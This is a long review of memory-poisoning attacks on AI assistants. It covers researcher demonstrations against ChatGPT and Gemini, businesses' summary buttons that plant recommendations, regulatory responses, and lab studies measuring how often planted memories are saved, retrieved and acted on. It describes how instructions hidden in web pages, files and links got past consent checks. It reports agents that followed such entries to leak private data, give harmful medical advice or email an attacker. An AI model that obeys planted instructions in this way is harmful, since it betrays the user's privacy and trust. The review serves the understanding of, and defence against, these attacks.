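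Without memory, that flaw exposed a single conversation. In the new demonstration, a web page planted an instruction in memory, and the Mac app then sent the attacker all of the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, in that conversation and every later one. Rehberger called the attack SpAIware. The leak could be invisible on screen, but users could find the planted instruction if they checked their memory list.

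OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, and Rehberger published his findings that month in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The fix closed the channel that had leaked the data, but websites and documents could still plant entries in ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger told users to keep reviewing their stored memories. In a comment quoted in CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT’s memory to expose a major security flaw*, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research".

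The security company Tenable soon found another way to plant memories through web pages. ChatGPT by then used a second model to read web pages, and that model had no access to the user's memories. Despite this separation, instructions from a malicious page could still reach the main model through the second model's output. An attacker could put the instructions in the comments under someone else's blog post, so a user who asked for a summary of a site they had good reason to trust could end up with a planted memory.

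Tenable rated the problem as medium severity and sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024. By mid-March 2025 it had asked for a status update six times, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, which lists the problem as unpatched. In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* again showed web text adding a memory, in a demonstration that used OpenAI's older GPT-4o model and in which the "Memory updated" notice was visible to the user. Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it found, but confirmed that several others could still be exploited on GPT-5.

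### Gemini and Google's severity rating

Rehberger told Google about a similar problem in Gemini in December 2024 and described it early the next year in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. At the time, only paying subscribers had the memory feature. The attack began when a user asked Gemini to summarise a document from an untrusted source.

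Gemini generally would not save memories while it was processing outside material. Rehberger got around this by making the save look like something the user wanted, so that Gemini stored the false entries only after the user replied in the same chat. The user did not know that agreeing would also change Gemini's memory. A system that treats any reply as consent can therefore record a planted entry as one the user endorsed.

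In the demonstration, Gemini stored several false facts, including that Rehberger was 102 years old, and used them when he later asked about his age. It also displayed a clear notice of the change with a link to the saved information page. The entries would have remained until the user removed them.

Google rated the problem as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, but told Rehberger that the product team might still fix it. He replied that the effect on an individual could be significant even if such attacks were rare. He also expected attacks to become more likely as models handled longer texts, because hidden instructions are harder to spot in a long response.

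A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* suggests how the company might have arrived at its rating. Google scored impact by the possible harm to users, including lost money or privacy, and by how many users were at risk. It scored probability by what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to discover the attack. The Gemini attack would score low on several of these criteria, since it affected only subscribers, required them to open a stranger's document and keep chatting, and produced a notice. Google paid up to $13,337 for a problem that scored high on both scales, but offered only public credit for one that scored low on both.

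Counting the notice in the product's favour makes sense if users read it, but the resulting rating will be too low for trusting users who don't. A notice is easier to see than the extra word that most of the Waterloo students missed, but the entry stays in memory after the notice has scrolled out of view.

Other researchers also thought companies were underestimating such attacks. In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants. One class of attack planted lasting instructions in Gemini's Saved Info, according to Bitdefender's *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*. Google called the research valuable. By June 2025 it had added filters for prompt injection and asked users to confirm more of Gemini's sensitive actions, Information Security Buzz reported.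 Rehberger had asked for a confirmation step before Gemini saved a memory, but it is unclear whether the new confirmations covered that.

### ZombieAgent

By 2025, ChatGPT could read users' email and files through connected apps, so a planted memory could do more damage than in 2024. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connected app, and from opening an attacker's web address stored in memory. These protections suggest that OpenAI had come to see planted memories as more than a source of wrong answers, despite how it had labeled Rehberger's first report.

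*ZombieAgent*, which the security company Radware published in January 2026, describes a way past both protections. The separation between memory and connected apps was incomplete, so a file that the user shared with ChatGPT could still write to memory. After the user shared the file once, ChatGPT followed the planted instructions before answering each message, including in new chats. In the demonstration, it leaked private data and saved any sensitive information the user mentioned later.

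The user would have had little chance to notice the attack. A file or email can look harmless while containing text that only the model is likely to read, and ChatGPT leaked the data before it showed an answer. The planted instructions were stored among the user's memories, but Radware wrote them to look legitimate.

Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave harmful advice because it relied on the false record. Closing every channel for leaking data would not have prevented this, because the attacker did not need to receive any data.

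Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware does not say in its timeline what OpenAI changed, so the fix may have stopped the leak without stopping shared files from writing to memory, as happened with SpAIware.

### Security flaw or mistaken model

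Vendors have some good reasons for not treating every false memory as a security flaw. Google's rules distinguish a vulnerability, a loophole that needs fixing, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature. An assistant with memory is supposed to save information it reads. When it saves a stranger's sentence, the model may have wrongly treated it as expressing the user's wishes, without any faulty code to repair.

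Models also make such mistakes when nobody is attacking them, as with the unsupported entries in Dash and colleagues' sample. Rehberger warned that ChatGPT sometimes uses its tools at random. If every unfounded entry counted as a security breach, reports of ordinary errors would overwhelm the people who handle breaches. Partly for this reason, Google's rules direct users to report factually wrong answers through a separate channel. According to SecurityWeek, the company has said that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

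Rehberger answers that planting an entry damages the integrity of the user's memories and of every conversation that draws on them. In computer security, integrity means that only authorised people can change data, and protecting it is as basic a goal as keeping data secret. Unlike a model's accidental error, a planted entry contains whatever the attacker wanted. An outsider's deletion of all a user's memories is also hard to see as a model error, since the model need not have said anything false.

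An October 2025 disclosure supports Rehberger's view. LayerX, a browser security company, found that a malicious web page could write to ChatGPT's memory by exploiting the user's logged-in session. The page sent a forged request straight to the account, so the attack did not require the model to read anything or misjudge what anyone wanted. Although this is an ordinary website flaw rather than a mistake by the model, the user ends up with the same false entry as in Rehberger's attack.

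LayerX reported that the ChatGPT memory entry was planted without the user's knowledge and followed the account to every device and browser. When the user later asked for code, ChatGPT might include harmful code in its answer, perhaps with a mild warning that was easy to overlook. LayerX notified OpenAI and withheld the technical details, but its report does not describe a fix.

How a memory was planted does matter for repairs. A company can normally fix a flaw that allows forged requests for good, whereas Tenable expects that prompt injection "will probably not be fixed systematically in the near future". The vendors are therefore right that planted memories don't have a simple patch. That is a reason to expect repeated attacks, but the result is still an intrusion. If a stranger changed the address in Otto's notebook, nobody would say that Otto had merely misremembered it, even if notebooks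 were impossible to lock.

Both companies later widened the range of such reports they accept. Google's March 2025 rules already covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account. In 2025 Google also moved AI problems from its abuse programme into a separate one, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek says the new programme covers "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment", which seems to describe a planted memory well.

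OpenAI (2026) kept the distinction between safety and security but began paying for reports of both. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts problems that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. These include attacks in which outside text makes an agent leak a user's information or do something harmful, if they work at least half the time. The threshold helps separate attacks from chance errors, but it would probably have excluded Rehberger's first web page attacks on ChatGPT, which were unreliable. The shop owner's false preference might not qualify either, since nothing leaked and recommending a slightly inferior product is hardly harmful in the usual sense.

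### Whether anyone was a victim

SpAIware, the Gemini attack and ZombieAgent were all demonstrations by researchers, with no confirmed victims. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that data theft had already occurred before OpenAI's fix. Radware's own report is the better source, and it describes only demonstrations. Radware sells protection against such attacks, so it would have had a strong reason to mention a real one.

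eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* quotes a Radware executive as saying that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot created by agents that run in the cloud. The remark does not identify an attack or a victim.

The lack of known victims is only modest evidence that nobody has used these methods. Someone whose data leaked might eventually learn of it from a fraudulent payment or a stolen account, but a false preference in an assistant's memory leaves no such trace. There is firmer evidence that companies have tried to plant memories for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) found companies' links on public websites that were designed to do this.

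## Companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories

Many websites have a button that sends the page to the reader's AI assistant for a summary. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these buttons also sent an instruction to remember a company as a trusted source. It called the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. The companies behind the buttons did this to win customers, not to test security as Rehberger and Tenable had.

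### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different promotional requests meant to influence an assistant's memory. The requests came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipes.

Microsoft's post gives the number of requests as "over 50" in its summary and 50 in its detailed account. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, reports over 50 companies, apparently because the number of requests was mistaken for the number of companies.

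These figures don't show how common the practice is. Thousands of links could carry the same request, and the email data would have missed links that nobody emailed. Microsoft also describes a growing trend, which is plausible, but a single 60-day count can't establish it. In June 2025, the search marketer Metehan Yesilyurt wrote in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* that nobody was using such buttons yet. By spring 2026, hundreds of bloggers were experimenting with AI buttons, according to Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, although not all of these buttons ask an assistant to remember anything.

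### A request in the user's name

Most of the attacks security researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT and Gemini hid instructions in something the assistant read. These buttons instead opened the assistant with a prewritten message that asked for a summary and a memory entry. Microsoft says the assistant followed these instructions automatically.

The assistant therefore received the request as if the user had typed it. Software that separates the user's instructions from outside text may not flag such a message. The phrase search that Dash and colleagues used would count many of these planted entries as requested by the user. A planted entry can appear to have the user's past endorsement, so such endorsement is an even poorer test of tampering than it seemed from ChatGPT's unprompted entries.

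### Who planted the entries

Every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. Many of the businesses had professional-looking websites, and one sold security products. Several requests concerned sites that give health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. The most aggressive requests put complete marketing copy, including product features, into the assistant's memory.

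Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add the buttons to a website, so a business needed no knowledge of hacking. The tools' makers openly promoted them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. Yesilyurt, who devised one such method, called it "SEO for AI memory", referring to search engine optimisation, the work of getting a website to appear higher in search results. Yesilyurt wrote that websites were losing visitors from Google and compared the buttons to building an email list.

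Asking an assistant to trust a website can also have effects that the company did not intend. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that treats the whole site as authoritative may give too much weight to what strangers post there, which could leave the company's own readers more exposed to someone else's attack.

### A finance chief and one click

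Microsoft described a hypothetical case in which a chief financial officer clicks a summary button on a blog post, and the button plants an entry in an AI assistant's memory. The entry praises Relecloud, a fictional company, as the best supplier for cloud computing investments. Weeks later, the officer asks the assistant to research cloud suppliers. It produces a detailed analysis that strongly recommends Relecloud, and the officer's company commits millions to a multiyear contract.

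The finance chief had several chances to notice:

| Moment | What was there to notice | Why it was easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the click | The request in the full link, which appears when the pointer rests on the button | The link is long, and the button promises only a summary |
| Just after the click | The request in the assistant's message box | The assistant acts on it at once |
| When the assistant saves the entry | A notice, in some products | Genuine entries produce the same notice |
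| In the following weeks | The entry in the list of memories | Nothing prompts the finance chief to look |
| When the recommendation arrives | Weak reasons or missing sources | The analysis is detailed and confident |
| Before signing | Better offers from other suppliers | The assistant may have left them out |

Microsoft advises users to ask why an assistant recommends something and to request references. But people may not look at references even when they have them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which hover and click rates for an assistant's sources stayed below 25% on every system. For ChatGPT, participants' hover rate was about 22% and their click rate about 12%. Participants were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

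Someone about to spend millions would presumably check more carefully than a participant in a user study. But checking the references might not reveal the problem, since they could all be genuine articles about Relecloud that the assistant looked up because of the planted entry.

The least realistic part of the story is that a company signs such a large contract based on one recommendation. Large purchases usually involve several people and competing offers. A planted entry could more easily put Relecloud on the shortlist or keep a better supplier off it.

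The example only partly illustrates the prediction that a single false entry in a store that is constantly used affects many decisions, because the finance chief may use the assistant every day but choose a cloud supplier only once in several years. Suppose again that the user follows the entry half the time and has a 1% chance of discovering it after each decision. If the entry is relevant to five decisions, it affects about 2.5 of them. An entry that made one website the trusted source on all financial matters might be relevant to 200 decisions, and would affect about 43.

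The effect of a planted entry therefore depends on how widely it applies as well as how often someone uses the assistant. Microsoft found broad requests, including one that promoted a financial blog as the place to go for a whole subject. The number of affected decisions also doesn't measure how serious each one is, since one bad contract could cost more than 43 minor mistakes.

### What the requests achieved

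Microsoft's researchers observed real attempts to plant recommendations, but the contract in the finance chief's story is hypothetical, even though Microsoft writes that the story "isn't a thought experiment". Microsoft does not report how many of the 50 requests produced a memory entry, how often an entry changed an answer or whether anyone lost money. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its only example of a successful entry uses a fictional website.

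Microsoft also doesn't report how many people clicked, although it published a search that employers can use to find staff who did. Its other examples of harm are hypothetical too, such as a small business that fails after a biased assistant recommends putting its reserves into cryptocurrency.

Marketers' figures don't show whether assistants saved the recommendations. Yesilyurt reported that the method was already working and showed charts of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. But a reader might click the button and then follow a link in the summary back to the website, which would count as a visit from an assistant even if the assistant had saved nothing.

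A Search Engine Land article gives more detailed figures for Leite's Culinaria, a food blog that added AI buttons and written summaries in June 2025. The blog received 1,835 visits from ChatGPT between November 2025 and March 2026, up from 232 in the same months a year earlier. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from the buttons rather than the summaries or the growing use of ChatGPT. Readers clicked most often for ingredient substitutions, 5,416 times, compared with 745 for summaries. Casey Markee, the consultant who wrote the article, says there is no evidence that the buttons directly make assistants cite a site more often at scale.

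Spurrett predicted that manipulation will probably occur where it brings a net benefit. These companies planted recommendations without good evidence of any benefit, presumably because adding a button costs almost nothing.

### Search optimisation, advertising or deception

One argument for treating the practice as search optimisation is that businesses have always competed to be found. Yesilyurt argues that every website in a search index already feeds language models, and that the buttons merely let a company guide how an assistant encounters its work. Markee compares a visible button to a bookmark, because the reader chooses to click, can edit the request and controls the resulting memory. That memory affects only the reader's own assistant, while traditional optimisation tries to change search results for everyone.

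Markee agrees that instructions hidden from the user are deceptive and advises websites to show the whole request. This is a good defence of a button labelled "Remember this site", but a weaker defence of another request Markee finds acceptable, which asks the assistant to associate a website with expertise in a subject. Unlike a bookmark, which only helps a reader find a page again, such a request could present the site as reliable and affect advice about its competitors.

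Others describe the entries as advertising, as in The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. In this view, the message is legitimate and the only fault is that it isn't labeled as an ad. Businesses are entitled to promote themselves, and people are used to companies calling themselves the best. Some of the requests Microsoft found contained ordinary marketing copy.

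People discount an advertiser's praise when they know who is paying for it. The finance chief would have been sceptical of Relecloud's praise of itself, but took it for the assistant's own conclusion. A label on the button would not be enough to prevent this, because the recommendation may appear weeks later. The assistant would have to keep the label with the memory entry and show it whenever the entry influenced an answer.

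The practice is arguably deceptive even if the entry is true, as it might be if Relecloud is the best supplier. The company presents the button as a way to get a summary but also uses it to try to change the assistant's later advice, and the user then mistakes the company's promotion for independent research. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing someone advertisements without their clear consent. A person who wanted a summary has little reason to look for a second request, even if, as a marketer could argue, anyone can read it in the message box. By the time they look, the assistant may have acted on it.

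Under US law, a practice is deceptive if it is material, likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and likely to affect what the consumer does, according to the law firm Reed Smith in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. An undisclosed memory request seems likely to mislead, but it is harder to establish that it is likely to affect a purchase without knowing how often these entries work.

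In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, the Chinese competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (陈 and 朱, 2026) propose judging material that companies publish to influence AI answers by whether it is true, whether the company spread it by fair means, whether people can recognise it as promotion and whether it misleads them. These questions suit memory entries too. Relecloud's entry might be true but would still fail the other three tests. Chen and Zhu add that statements that are not obviously false can mislead when a company selects and repeats them. They also say that Chinese law can treat invented rankings as false advertising without proof that an AI system used them or that a customer was fooled.

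The buttons that Microsoft describes are best classed as deceptive advertising, because they concealed a promotion behind an offer to summarise. This classification holds whether or not altering an assistant's memory also counts as interfering with the user's mind. A button that openly offers to add a company to the assistant's memory is closer to search optimisation, as long as the assistant saves only what the user agreed to.

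### Responses since February 2026

Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot, including filters for known attack patterns, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It never named the 31 companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they stopped planting recommendations.

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers in its search engine. The clarification added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google can lower the ranking of sites that break these policies or remove them from results, but the policies apply to Google Search, not to ChatGPT's memory. Markee sees no clear way for Google to penalise a site because a reader saved it in an assistant's memory.

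Another part of the policy might still apply. Google also prohibits malicious practices that create a mismatch between what users expect and what happens, such as software that makes unwanted changes to browser settings. A summary button that plants a memory resembles this, although Google does not list it as an example.

The FTC (2026), the US federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their own systems for ideological ends. The proposal, open for comment until 31 July, was not aimed at outside businesses that plant memory entries, but those businesses could still fall under the general ban on deceptive conduct that the agency enforces.

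China has acted against a related practice, the mass publication of false material to sway AI answers, which a state television programme exposed in March 2026. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* explains that existing law already prohibits misleading claims and requires businesses to identify advertising clearly. In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small firm 50,000 yuan for inventing rankings, as IT之家 reported in *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* (2026). Pentzek's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (2026) reports that China also has voluntary industry standards that cover manipulation. By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have penalised a company for planting an entry in an assistant's memory.

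It is also unclear whether toolmakers would be liable. A court in Hangzhou ordered two companies to stop offering AI tools that wrote fake promotional posts and to pay 100,000 yuan in damages, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). But the FTC set aside its earlier order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate customer reviews, because the alleged facts did not amount to a violation, according to JD Supra's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*.

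Makers of the button tools advertised influence over an assistant's memory as a reason to use them. This weakens the defence they could likewise offer, that the tools also create plain summary links.

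## Tests of how often planted memories are stored, recalled and acted on

Microsoft counted companies' attempts to plant recommendations, but not how often an assistant saved one or later followed it. Laboratory studies can measure both, because researchers plant the false memories themselves and can see what the assistant stores and does. The reported attack success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, partly because some studies measure whether the assistant saves the false memory and others measure whether it later retrieves or uses it.

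Early studies made some of these steps easy for the attacker. AgentPoison (2024) assumed that the attacker had direct access to the memory store. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries to an agent whose memory several users shared. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA got over 95% of its entries stored and succeeded about 70% of the time, but largely on agents with little else in memory. In several 2026 studies, the attacker controlled only a document that the assistant reads.

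### The sleeper memory study

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these studies, *Hidden in Memory*. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory can sit unused until a relevant conversation. They made 700 pairs, each with a document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory about the user. A simulated user asked an ordinary question about the document, and the researchers checked whether the assistant saved the false memory.

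In 500 of the pairs, the false memory was a preference, belief or personal detail, such as liking a brand. In the other 200, it was supposed to make an agent do something harmful later, such as leaking private data.

The researchers then tested 400 of the false memories, 200 of each kind, in new conversations without the document. Half of these conversations were related to the false memory and half were not. The agents worked in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

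The study reports three rates. The writing rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant saved the false memory. The retrieval rate is the share of saved false memories that the system fetched in a later conversation. The usage rate covers only conversations where the model was given the false memory, and is the share of these in which its answer or actions reflected that memory. A language model judged whether they did, and agreed with human judges on 97.5% of the agent tests. It agreed with them less closely on ordinary conversations, where a memory can influence an answer to varying degrees.

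The results for six models were as follows, with usage rates for related conversations and tasks only:

| Model | Saved a false preference, belief or detail | Saved a harmful memory for an agent | Used it in a related conversation | Acted on it in a related agent task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
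| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 depends on an attack that the researchers had refined beforehand. With an older attack, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the same memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved none, although DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 79%.

These writing rates are for assistants that save memories themselves. Some products leave this to a separate program that reads the conversation afterwards. In the study, that program saw the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so it could save a false memory only if the answer repeated it. With this setup, GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75% for preferences and similar memories and 46.5% for harmful agent memories.

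When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing in the agent tests, it openly refused 61% of the time, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious request. When GPT-5.5 saved nothing, it openly refused 2% of the time and almost always just answered the question. Both responses keep the false memory out, but users who only get an answer aren't warned not to trust the document.

### Why relevance matters

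The system retrieved 90% to 98% of the false memories when the new conversation was related to them, but only 3% to 18% when it was not. The models also used unrelated memories much less often than related ones, at most 6% of the time in ordinary conversations and 6% to 17% of the time in agent tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a false memory works best when it looks like useful background for the task. Of five kinds of false memory, false preferences for a product or brand had the highest rate of influence, affecting an average of 41.5% of conversations, related and unrelated combined. The shop owner's note would therefore probably affect an answer about accounting software, but probably not one about dinner.

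How often planted memories come up in unrelated conversations depends on the search method. In the main tests, a language model chose which memories to retrieve. The researchers also tried embedding search, which always returned a fixed number of entries. When it returned 15, false preferences and similar memories came up in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations, compared with 3% to 6% when it returned five. For agents, harmful memories came up in at least 98% of unrelated tasks whether the search returned five entries or 15, because they resembled the kinds of requests people make of agents.

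### From three rates to one

The paper's abstract highlights that planted memories caused the attacker's intended actions in 60% to 89% of evaluations. This range covers only agent tasks related to the memory, and only cases where the model already had the memory in front of it. To find out how often an attack works from start to finish, we have to multiply the three rates:

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{saved})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{saved})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

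For GPT-5.5 in related agent tasks, the paper gives 79.0%, 98.7% and 83.3%:

$$0.790\times0.987\times0.833\approx0.650$$

Out of 100 attempts, the assistant saved 79 false memories, the system retrieved 78 of them, and the agent acted on 65. Out of 100 attempts with unrelated tasks, the assistant saved 85, the system retrieved 17, and the agent acted on two. Both saving rates are lower than the 91.5% in the main results. Using that rate instead would raise the first result from 65% to about 75%.

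The headline range is most misleading for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its 60% usage rate falls within that range, but it saved only three of 100 harmful memories in the related tests. The agent retrieved and acted on all three, so its overall success rate was 3%. Across the five models in this calculation, which excludes DeepSeek, overall success rates ranged from 3% to 66% in related agent tasks and never exceeded 5% in unrelated ones.

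An abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives the same 60% to 89% as a share of successful injections, meaning saved memories, instead of retrieved ones. For GPT-5.5, the choice of denominator makes little difference in related tasks, where the 65 actions are 82% of the 79 saved memories and 83% of the 78 retrieved ones. The difference is larger in unrelated tasks, where the two actions are 2.4% of the 85 saved memories but 11.8% of the 17 retrieved ones.

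The overall rate can also understate the risk to someone who uses an agent every day, because it covers only one later task and a saved memory may affect many. Suppose that each saved memory had a 2.4% chance of causing a harmful action in every unrelated task, independently of the others. Over 100 tasks, the chance of at least one such action would be about 91%. This estimate is rough, because some memories would never be relevant enough to come up and the 2.4% is based on only two cases.

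### How much depends on the product

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the main commercial models inside imitations of their own vendors' products. They reconstructed these imitations partly from leaked instructions. In a separate test, they placed models in imitations of other vendors' products. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of the false memories in the imitation of ChatGPT, 3% in the imitation of Claude and 1% in the imitation of Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 36% in the imitation of Claude and 77% in the imitation of ChatGPT.

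The rate at which planted memories are stored therefore depends on more than the model. The imitations differed in their instructions, their memory tools and how they marked documents, and the imitation of Claude included a warning that stored memories might be malicious. This suggests that vendors could reduce the risk without retraining their models. However, GPT-5.5 may have saved less partly because the memory tool was unfamiliar, in which case it might also have failed to save memories that users wanted.

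The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of four real websites, choosing attacks that had already worked on the same models in the laboratory. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These figures show that laboratory successes carry over to real products, but they do not measure how often a new attack would succeed.

Results also depend on the task. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested 29 versions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agent first looked up company rules and saved them, including a false rule to send copies of emails to an outside address. Later, the user asked it to draft a status email. Seven versions sent the attacker a copy in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so in some runs.

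GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the user had asked only for a draft and these models hardly sent any emails. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in six of 20. The tools were simulated, and the user had told the agent to save the rules it found, so the rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The results still show that a model can store a harmful instruction, appear safe in one task and follow the instruction in another.

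### Agents that save and retrieve more freely

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) is a systematic study of memory poisoning in agents. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running code. The researchers used it to compare two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

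Hermes saved the false memory in 67% of cases, compared with 34% for OpenClaw. Saved false memories affected the agent's later behaviour 65% of the time in Hermes and 17% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the averages gives overall rates of roughly 43% and 6%, about a sevenfold difference.

Dash, Ge and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it loads its memory into the model's context at the start of every session. OpenClaw's model sees stored memories only when it searches for them. The features that help Hermes remember a user's preferences over long jobs also make it easier to exploit. This explanation is plausible, but the study compares only two agents, which may differ in other relevant ways.

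This result is relevant to the prediction that users act on more false entries when a store better meets the trust conditions. If the model is the store's user, Hermes comes closer than OpenClaw to constant use and easy access, and it followed more false memories. However, OpenClaw's 17% includes cases where the model never looked at the entry. The result therefore shows that easy access exposes a model to more false entries, but not that it makes the model less critical of the ones it reads.

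The study also tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best detected 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless material. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit instruction, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining another defence, PIGuard, narrowed this gap to less than two percentage points, but it caught only 47% of the ordinary-looking attacks, and no other defence caught more. These tools look for signs of a command, and a false fact or preference may contain none. The note about the shop owner's favourite company, for instance, is worded just as a true one would be.

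The tests used only one model and simplified how some of the false material reached the agent, so detection rates may differ in real products. But better software would still have trouble telling a plausible false fact from a true one by its wording alone.

### What happens over many tasks

Most of these tests check one later conversation or task. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed with Microsoft and published in November, follows planted memories over sequences of up to 60 sessions. Its 155 sequences cover tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. An agent read the attacker's text once and then continued with ordinary work, while the researchers tracked what it stored, retrieved and did.

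The researchers compared five open-source memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Before they adapted the attack to each system, four stored at least part of it in about 98% or more of sequences, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%. But the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 8% to 21% of later tasks.

Much of the difference arose in retrieval rather than storage. Graphiti, which organises memory as a network of facts, stored the attack as reliably as most of the others but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions, compared with 90% for a system called A-MEM. In one case, Graphiti kept the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only facts that omitted it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) likewise point out in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that how a system summarises, merges and deletes entries affects whether a planted one is later retrieved.

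Even when the false material was retrieved, the agent followed it only about a quarter of the time in four systems and 14% in Mem0. Adapting the attack to each system increased its reach to between 9% and 46% of later tasks.

Yang and colleagues also found that false memories spread. If an agent follows a planted instruction and saves a record of what it did, the record may contain the instruction too. Before the attack was adapted, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved false material included some that had spread this way. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always remove the instruction. The copies may also make an instruction look like an established practice.

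### Whether a full memory protects the user

The main objection to the high success rates is that many come from agents with almost nothing in memory besides the planted memories. Sunil and colleagues tested this on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients and uses one memory for all staff. The attacker, posing as an ordinary user, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another.

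With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on the model GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. The agent retrieved only the three closest matches to each question, so genuine entries could take the place of false ones. Llama still stored almost all the false entries, but the genuine examples seem to have kept it working as intended.

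This is a strong effect from only six entries. Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, which may hold millions of records, would be even harder to attack. But the protection weakened when the agent retrieved more entries, and with ten, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. The experiment also used only one pair of patients and two small, older models.

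The number of entries on the same subject probably matters more than the total number. A hospital may have many correct records about a patient, but the shop owner's assistant may have no other entry about accounting software, so a false preference has little competition even among hundreds of memories about her family and holidays. Pulipaka and colleagues found that existing memories usually made little difference to whether an assistant saved a false one. They also tested retrieval by embeddings in stores of 40 to 60 memories. The search found the false memory in at least 90% of related conversations, even when it returned only five entries.

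Planted memories can also persist through ordinary use. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using models from DeepSeek and Qwen. On average, OpenClaw saved the planted instruction in 74% of trials and Claude Code in 67%. In separate trials of later sessions, OpenClaw followed the instruction 56% of the time and Claude Code 82%. The researchers found no consistent decline after up to five harmless interactions. The agents also answered the user's original question correctly in more than 80% of cases, so the user would often have had no sign that anything was wrong.

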